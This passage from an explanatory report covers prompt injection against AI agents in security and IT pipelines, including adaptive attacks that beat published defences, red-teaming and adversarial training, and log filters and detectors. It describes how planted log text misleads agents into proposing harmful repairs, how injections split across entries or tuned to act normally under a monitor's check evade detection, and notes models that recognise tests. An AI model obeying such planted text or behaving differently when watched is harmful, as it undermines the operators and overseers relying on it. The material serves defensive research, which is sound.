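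After fixing a weakness, the tester replays the attacks that worked and searches for new ones. Replaying alone is weak evidence that the fix works. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences against the same models without fixing anything, and the sequences worked in only 67% of 186 trials. A more conservative definition of success may explain part of the drop, but a tester who replays each attack only once could still credit the fix for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. The tester also needs to search for new attacks because the fix may block only the wording already found.

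### How testers generate attacks

A fixed test set is a collection of attacks written in advance. It is easy to run, and teams that use the same set can compare results. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles email, calendars, travel bookings and similar tasks, comes with such a set. But people usually wrote the attacks against older or different models. In Jain and colleagues' replays, attack sequences that had worked on one model worked on a different one in only 12% of trials. A developer may also have trained the new model on the same attacks or similar ones.

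The other methods generate new attacks for the system under test. Nasr and colleagues describe them all as a loop with four steps: propose candidate texts, score each one by sending it to the target, select the most promising, and update how candidates are proposed before the next round.

In automated search, a language model proposes the attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a selection of past attempts and the target's responses, and asked for eight new versions in each round. A second model rated every attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass/fail result would not have shown which failed attempts came close. The program kept its best attempts in a grid sorted by length and diversity, which stopped it from endlessly refining a single idea.

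Reinforcement learning also changes the parameters of the attacking model. The model writes a group of candidates, and each one earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The training software compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

It then makes candidates with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. If two of eight candidates work, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so the successes get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the attacking model learns nothing from the round, so training is hard to start against a well-defended target. Once trained, the model can produce attacks on new tasks quickly. *PISmith* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.95 for such a model against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, on which every fixed attack had failed.

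Gradient methods are the standard choice for attacking image classifiers, where a small change to a pixel has a small effect. They are less reliable for text because replacing one word can change a language model's behaviour unpredictably.

In a human red team, people devise the attacks. They are slow and expensive, and they vary in skill, but they can pursue ideas that an attacking model would miss or refuse to write. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a public competition in March and April 2025. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4%, and every system tested failed at least some of the time.

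### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr, who also led the Gmail study, published results with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They later presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, an academic security conference. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using the kind of attack they thought most likely to break each one.

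Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four add a separate detector, and two rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids. The others address prompt injection. Unless otherwise noted, the table gives the share of attacked tasks in which the researchers found a successful attack.

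| Defence | How it is meant to work | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model can tell it from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreak examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
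| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data stops a second model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and flags repeated tool calls | 95% |

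The detector figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figure is for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The search succeeded against MELON on 76% of tasks when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and on 95% when it had information about how the defence worked.

The successful attacks exploited the assumptions behind each defence. Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. Attacks on the trained models often imitated the developer's instructions. Attack texts that passed the detectors looked like ordinary office notes. MELON's second run asks the model only for a summary, so the attacking model wrote instructions that applied during the user's real task and told the target model to behave normally when summarising.

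Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 95% against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, compared with rates as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The starting rate varied widely with the underlying model. The next table covers the defences they tested with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. The attack rates are again shares of attacked tasks, from a subset of 80. The search could query the target up to 800 times per task, although the median successful search against undefended Gemini needed only 13 queries.

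| Defence | Gemini: fixed attacks | Gemini: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attacks | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
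| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used them to test a new defence on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defence. The search, however, succeeded against the undefended model on 75% of tasks.

The GPT-5 Mini results are also all below 90%, whereas the paper's headline figure is above 90% for most defences. Spotlighting seems to have helped, since the drop from 75% to 47% is larger than chance would easily produce in 80 tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the results for Gemini better than those for GPT-5 Mini. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. Newer models have since replaced both.

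The human competition had more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and they earned more points for shorter attacks. At least one participant beat each challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search program attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario while the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program outperformed the other two.

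The humans' success rates per submission were much lower. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, but only 0.4% did with MELON in place. Even so, MELON didn't stop a group of people who could keep submitting.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, since most of their chosen attacks couldn't succeed against them. Their finding concerns defences that depend on a model judging text correctly. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had found the same weakness in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where they bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) noted in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective had later shown limited robustness.

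### What repeated attempts add

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by trying again. Their benchmark, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, pits one language model against another for up to 15 rounds. The attacking model sees the defender's earlier responses and whether each attempt succeeded. The defender keeps no memory of earlier rounds, like a pipeline that examines each file separately.

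Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. The nine pairings each fought five battles in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles. The table gives the share of battles that the attacker had won by the end of the first and last rounds.

| Defender | After 1 round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
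| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for the full 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. In the revised results, the success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

More attempts help partly because the attacker has more chances to get lucky, but learning from earlier attempts seems to matter more. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none. An intruder who plants text in a log file usually can't see how the model responded, so they can't learn this way from the live pipeline. But if the company uses a commercial model, the intruder can rent the same one and practise on it.

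Memory also helped the defender. Across three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 battles when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 when it did. A pipeline that compares new inputs with recent suspicious ones might benefit similarly.

The averages hide large differences between models. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal a password in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. When attackers forged a reviewer's score, Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. A team choosing a model for triage would learn more from testing attacks on its own task than from a general ranking.

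The follow-up also shows why each fix needs its own retest. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. Two kinds of forged authority stopped working, but the password still leaked in 18 of 45 battles, the same as before.

These tests used no tools, and newer models have since replaced all three. Most pairings had only five battles per scenario, so the larger follow-ups provide better evidence about particular weaknesses than the main results do.

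### Training a model on the attacks that testers find

Successful attacks can also become training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes the usual process. While the attacking model practises, software saves every text that made the agent carry out the attacker's task, together with the user's task the agent was working on. The developer then trains the agent on these contaminated tasks.

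One method, supervised fine-tuning, records what the agent does on a clean version of a task and trains it to do the same when the planted text is present. The other, reinforcement learning, lets the agent act and gives it the reward

$$r = U(1 - I),$$

where $U$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $I$ is 1 if it carries out the injected one. Otherwise they are 0. The agent gets the reward only if it does the user's work and ignores the injection, so refusing the whole task earns nothing.

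A study by He and colleagues tested whether more successful attacks make better training data. The researchers ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each collection of attacks. They then attacked the trained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three methods that were not used in training, two of which could make about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. The last column is for the researchers' own attacker.

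| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
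| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer from both models, yet its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The evidence for this is thin. Two of the three differences amount to only one or two tasks, and on Llama the collections were nearly the same size. Only the gap between 19 and 11 is large, and chance alone would produce one that size about one time in ten. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

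PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the strongest defence every time, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. He and colleagues think variety is what counts. An attacking model that discovers one effective trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn its reward repeatedly by rewording it. Both older attackers include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

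PIPETTE measures the variety of attacks by the strategies they use. A language model describes how the text of each successful attack redirected the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. A language model grader then rates from 0 to 1 how fully the list explains a new attack. If the rating is $E$, a successful attack receives an extra reward based on $1 - E$, so an attack rated 0.9 receives 0.1 and one rated 0.2 receives 0.8. Failed attacks receive no extra reward.

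The researchers also used the ratings to test how well each collection explained attacks from outside it. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement. He and colleagues also don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

Training against attacks can also make an agent worse at its job. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to 15%. He and colleagues attribute this partly to agents learning to stop work whenever data looks suspicious. In a security pipeline, where most data looks suspicious, such agents would stop most of the time.

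The full method addresses this by scoring each word of the agent's output. During training, software calculates how likely the word would be if the agent had instructions to ignore the planted text, and how likely if it had instructions to obey it. The software rewards words that are more likely in the first case. The method also trains the agent to check that each planned action serves the user's request. With both additions, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

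Searches with up to 250 attempts per task hijacked agents trained with the full method on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and the search. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger search succeeded on 92.5% of tasks before training and 10% afterwards. But the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and was not told how PIPETTE works. The same search succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues, using a much stronger attacking model, reached 96% against the 70-billion-parameter version. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that PIPETTE has not yet been tested against a really strong attacker.

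PIPETTE also collects its attacks only once, from the untrained agent, so it can't find weaknesses that training introduces. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training works only when the attacker keeps searching as the model changes, and even then only against the kinds of attack in the search. Malware detectors showed the same limit when attackers used code fragments that were missing from their training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI says its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

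### How well current models resist injection

The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems and launched a public tracker in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public, did worst at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a compromise rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

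Security teams that want to keep their logs in-house have reason to choose a model with public weights, which they can run on their own machines. These figures suggest that they may give up a lot of resistance to injection by doing so, and should test the model before connecting any tools. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. It developed some of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model came last on this test.

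Developers' own figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat examined the safety documents of four companies in 2026. Anthropic had published injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, including a browser test with 129 environments. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered one setting and used a fixed set of known attacks. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used AgentDojo. A low figure from one company could therefore reflect an easier test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer flagship models.

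### What a passed test shows

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none of them works. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is about $3/n$. An upper limit of 1% still allows an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts up to a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

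Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of that model, which newer ones have replaced. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

The likely reason is that some cases are much weaker than others. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt in every case, and another always fails in 5% of cases and never fails in the rest. The attacker's single-attempt success rate is 5% against both. After 100 attempts per case, the attacker has beaten the first model in 99% of cases and the second in only 5%. The single-attempt rate therefore doesn't determine the rate after 100 attempts, and a tester who wants to know the latter has to make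 100 attempts on each case.

Dependence between runs also weakens the $3/n$ rule. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which 72 scenarios run ten times each produced no successful injections. It reports that a researcher's new attack then worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. Treating the 720 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test amounts to 72 attempts, and the limit is 4%. Both limits are far below the new attack's success rate because they apply only to attacks like those in the test.

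More runs can't solve that problem. Three hundred rewordings of one trick count as 300 attempts in the formula but provide little evidence about any other trick. It is therefore worth asking a vendor how many distinct techniques the test covered and how many attempts the attacker had on each case, as Help Net Security suggests, and whether the attacker knew the defence.

A passed test supports a claim about one version of the pipeline, facing attackers with a stated aim, knowledge, set of methods and budget. Nasr and colleagues point out that an experiment can't prove that a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken. A failed test is more conclusive, since a single working attack shows that the weakness exists. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools is a reason to test again.

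Newer models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which makes the results less certain. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models expressed that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. To make tests harder to recognise, pipeline owners can plant test attacks among real alerts while keeping the agent's tools disconnected from live systems.

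## Filters on what the model reads and writes

Training and testing lower the chance that planted text will sway a language model, but no model resists every attempt. Pipeline owners can also filter the model's input and output. Input filters change or block data before the model reads it, and output filters check the answer before a person or program acts on it.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed without such filters. Its benchmark, LogInject, appeared in July 2026 and contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are adversarial. The text planted in these entries is meant to hide an intruder's activity, cause a false alarm, extract information or take over the model's output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and 88.2% at most, against three production language models that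 the abstract does not name.

*The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports a much lower rate. Five open models summarised security logs under nine conditions, and the attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%). Differences in the models, the planted text and the scoring could all contribute to the gap, so neither figure predicts the rate for a particular company.

### Normalising and escaping

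The simplest input filter normalises raw text, which means rewriting it in a standard form. Attackers can hide words from later filters by inserting invisible characters or swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests injection detectors against both tricks. Normalising removes the invisible characters and replaces the look-alikes with ordinary letters. It can't safely reverse every disguise. For example, some attackers replace letters with digits, but changing digits back to letters would also corrupt the genuine numbers in logs.

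Escaping converts characters that have a structural meaning into visible symbols. If an attacker puts a line break and a closing tag in a user-agent string, the escaped value can't appear to end the record and start a new one. Many filters also shorten long values. According to the security vendor PointGuard AI, the AI assistant OpenClaw used to write unfiltered header values to logs that a language model might later read, and a 2026 patch now cleans and truncates them.

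These steps take little compute and are predictable because they don't depend on what the text means. For the same reason, a persuasive sentence in plain English passes through them unchanged.

### False explanations that lead to a harmful repair

A stricter filter replaces everything an outsider could have written. The most thoroughly described example comes from AIOps, the use of agents to find out why an IT system is failing and to repair it. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents AIOpsDoom, an automated attack on such agents, and a filter against it.

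The simulated attacker has no account on the system and doesn't know which model or agent the company uses. AIOpsDoom explores the public website and lists every place that accepts input. It then sends malformed requests with planted text in their headers, cookies and form fields, and asks for pages that don't exist. Applications usually record errors in detail so engineers can investigate them, and the planted text ends up in those records. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 contaminated entries.

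The planted text gives a false but plausible cause for the errors, such as an incompatible software version, and recommends a repair that would weaken the system. It doesn't tell the agent to ignore its instructions. The flood of failed requests also sets off an alert, which starts the agent's investigation. The planted explanation fits the errors the agent can see, so the agent proposes the attacker's repair as its own conclusion.

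Pasquini and colleagues tested this attack on three applications, using two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, downgrade a program to a vulnerable version or weaken a security setting. The agent proposed the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. The more advanced design, running on GPT-4.1, still did so in 82% of its trials.

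A language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. They counted proposals, so a person who had to approve each repair could still have stopped a harmful one. But the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details of their own, such as the exact version of the web server.

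For comparison, the researchers tried ten ordinary prompt injections in the same kind of request, against the application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded. In about half the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures.

The attack worked least often, in 82% of trials, on an application that recorded only web addresses. Web addresses encode spaces and punctuation, which garbled the planted text, and the agent sometimes ignored it. A normaliser that decodes addresses for easier reading would remove this accidental protection. It would be safer to decode a copy for the detector and leave the model's copy encoded.

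### Replacing text that outsiders wrote

Before the agent goes live, AIOpsShield, the filter that Pasquini and colleagues built, finds the fields that outsiders can write to. It runs AIOpsDoom's tools against the company's application, with a harmless marker string in place of the planted text, and searches the resulting logs, metrics and traces for the marker. A language model then writes a pattern for each kind of record that contained the marker, separating the fields where it appeared from those the system supplied.

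When the agent later asks for data, AIOpsShield replaces every outsider-written value with a label and a number. It gives the same value the same label every time, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused 50 errors. The original logs stay intact for human analysts. Applied to the web request from the earlier example, the filter would work roughly like this:

```
before: uri=/products?id=[database command]
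        user_agent=[sentence vouching for the traffic]  status=500
after:  uri=Address#7  user_agent=Useragent#42  status=500
```

The researchers generated between 12 and 132 patterns per application and repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. But AIOpsShield located the vulnerable fields with the same tools that AIOpsDoom uses to reach them, so the test was unlikely to include a field that the setup had missed. A more thorough attacker might find such a field, and a software update might create one. Some records also have too little structure for a pattern to capture, and the filter doesn't cover other routes to the agent, such as a malicious tool.

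AIOpsShield did little harm to the agent's ordinary work. With GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 of 36 with it. However, the 12 tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a misconfigured port, and neither seems to require reading what a visitor typed. The agent never solved five of the tasks, even without the filter.

Security analysts often have to read user-written text. In the example above, the filter removes the assurance that the traffic is legitimate, but it also removes the database command, which is the evidence of an attack. Pasquini and colleagues designed AIOpsShield on the premise that user-written text has limited value in diagnosing faults. They expect their attack to work in security operations centres too, but they leave that setting to future work and did not test AIOpsShield there.

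The problem is worst with decoys that defenders set up to attract intruders, because almost all the useful information about a visit is text the attacker wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that an intruder can write anything on a decoy that accepts input, expecting a defender to read it.

The labels preserve some evidence, such as 40 different usernames tried from one IP address, which may be enough to detect password guessing. But the model can't use them to distinguish a database attack from a mistyped URL. The pipeline could first run conventional pattern-matching tools on the original text and give the model their findings, for example that the URL matches a rule for SQL injection. This would give the model evidence in words the attacker didn't choose, but only for attacks that a rule covers.

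*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent normally reads only records with fixed types of value, while variable text is stored separately. A cryptographic fingerprint ties each text to its record, and the agent can fetch the text when needed. Fetching it brings back the original risk, because the agent then reads what the attacker wrote.

### Marking untrusted text

When the model must read such text, the software can at least wrap it in tags that mark it as data. This filter does not classify the text or remove any of it, so the evidence is preserved. An attacker who can guess the closing tag might be able to forge it, so the software should escape any tags inside the data or generate a random tag for each request.

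Even a tag that nobody can forge works only if the model follows it. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, gpt-4o-mini often did not. *Agent-Native Telemetry* likewise describes the tags around fetched text as a mitigation, not a guarantee.

### Detecting injections with a second model

An injection detector is usually a small classifier that scores untrusted text. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the text or asks a person to review it. Detectors are popular partly because teams can add one without changing the main model, but it is hard to predict which detector will work.

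*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the data that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, so that every output was known to be harmless, and then repeated the calls with planted text. A third benchmark, BIPIA, has instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows five of the detectors. The second and third columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last three use a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate.

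| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
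| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard scored 95.1% on BIPIA but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu attributes this gap to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so the BIPIA score mostly measured how well it recognised familiar material. Horizon-Labs was trained on inputs that resemble agents' data and did best on both agent benchmarks, although its training data did not overlap with any of the three benchmarks.

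Liu also asked two general-purpose models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, whether each output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At the same false-positive rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. These figures are all upper limits because the attacks were fixed. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks had already beaten PIGuard and three other detectors.

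Logs may be even harder to filter. *LogJack* (April 2026), a study of text planted in cloud logs, found that log formatting defeated every input detector it tested, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and an open-source project. Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on every line their agents read. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of the planted text and DataSentinel missed 85% of it, though none of the three raised a false alarm.

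Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of Liu's AgentDojo injections but none of the injections that gave a false explanation of an error, even though both tests used the same version of the detector. Most detectors are trained to recognise attempts to override a model's instructions. A false explanation of an error contains no such attempt and looks much like the notes engineers write to each other.

### Splitting a message across log entries

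An attacker can also evade a detector by splitting a message across several inputs. Suppose the detector scores each log entry separately and blocks any that score above 0.5. The attacker divides the message among the usernames in four failed logins. Each phrase looks harmless and scores about 0.1, so the detector passes all four entries. When an analyst later asks about recent logins, the pipeline pastes the entries into one prompt, and the model reads the phrases together.

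Karanjai and colleagues call this technique Context Stitching, and it succeeded 76.4% of the time. That is 7 percentage points below the average for LogInject's attacks without defences, so splitting the message seems to reduce the attacker's success only slightly.

The obvious remedy is to scan the assembled prompt instead of each entry. This has to happen when the analyst asks the question, because the pipeline can't know earlier which entries the answer will bring together. Scanning more text also causes more false alarms. Many detectors can read only a short passage at once, so the software divides a long document into $N$ windows and flags the document if any window exceeds the threshold. If each harmless window has a false-positive rate of $p$, the rate for the whole document is

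$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. A false-positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require about 0.0025% per window. These figures assume that errors in different windows are independent. Neighbouring windows often contain similar text, so the document's real rate would probably be lower than 98% but still far above 1%.

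### How many flags are real

Even without long documents, false alarms can swamp the real flags, as with the malware scanner in the earlier calculation, and the problem grows as attacks become rarer. Suppose a company processes 1,000,000 events, 100 of which contain an injection, and its detector catches 95% of injections with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 injections and 9,999 harmless events, so the share of flags that are real is

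$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or fewer than one in a hundred. An analyst who spent one minute on each flag would need 168 hours to find the 95 injections.

For half of the flags to be real, the detector could flag only 95 harmless events. Its false-positive rate $f$ would have to satisfy

$$f \times 999{,}900 = 95 \quad \Rightarrow \quad f \approx 0.0095\%,$$

about one harmless event in 10,500. That is roughly 105 times lower than 1%.

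Existing tests are too small to show whether any detector is that good. A tester would need to see no false alarms in about 31,600 harmless events to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.0095%. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, which shows only that its rate on such data is probably below 0.9%. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7%. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold for a rate of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries, so each false alarm changes the measured rate by one percentage point.

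Security data probably makes matters worse, because harmless text about attacks resembles an attack. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate should be lower in a real pipeline. But none of the detectors they trained had both a false-alarm rate of 10% or lower on these prompts and an F1 score of at least 0.95 at any threshold.

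A pipeline can raise the share of flags that are real by giving the detector fewer harmless events. If a check that uses less compute first narrows the million events to 10,000 that still include all 100 injections, the same detector flags 95 injections and 99 harmless events, so almost half of its flags are real. The check might keep only records in which the fields written by outsiders contain several words of ordinary language. An attacker who learned this rule could try to write an injection that the check would discard before the detector saw it.

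Requiring two detectors to agree would also help if their mistakes were independent. With the same rates for each, they would jointly flag about 90 injections and 100 harmless events. But detectors trained on similar text probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

### What happens after a flag

Many deployments delete whatever the detector flags. In Liu's tests, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. If that message is deleted, an agent that needs the confirmation can't finish its task. PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks by flagging 29.5% of the tool outputs, because most tasks need several outputs and one false alarm is enough to block a task.

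In a security pipeline, deleting suspicious input can also help an attacker hide an intrusion. Suppose an intruder's requests fill a batch of log entries, and one of them contains an obvious injection. If a filter deletes the whole batch, the record of the intrusion never reaches the model. The injection then only has to trigger the filter, so the attacker benefits from making it easy to detect.

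It is safer to replace only the suspicious passage, keep the original available to analysts, and treat the flag as evidence of an attack. Check Point's system similarly reported both the malware and the injection inside it. With a high false-positive rate, though, analysts would again face thousands of false alarms.

The pipeline also has to wait for the detector's result. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (October 2026) describes how researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that can read a user's Gmail messages. They first sent an email with a plainly written hidden instruction. Manus warned the user, but the researchers say it had already begun to follow the instruction when a security mechanism stopped it.

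They then disguised some harmless JavaScript with a rare method of writing code that uses only a few different characters. Manus ran the code on a server, apparently while trying to decode the text for display, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

The warning was accurate but came too late to prevent anything. A detector that runs alongside the agent can help with an investigation, but to prevent harm it has to hold the data back until it has finished checking it. The case also shows that normalising can be dangerous, so software that decodes a disguised message should translate it without running any part of it.

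### Checking the output

The simplest output filter checks the model's answer against a schema, which describes the fields and values the answer may contain. If the only permitted verdicts are "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious", the filter rejects anything else, including a refusal. For agents, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends that every tool declare the inputs it accepts, and that a broker between the agent and the tools check each call and remove secrets before the tool runs.

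A schema, like the fixed answers in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, stops malformed answers but not false ones. To catch a false answer of "benign", the filter has to compare the answer with the evidence.

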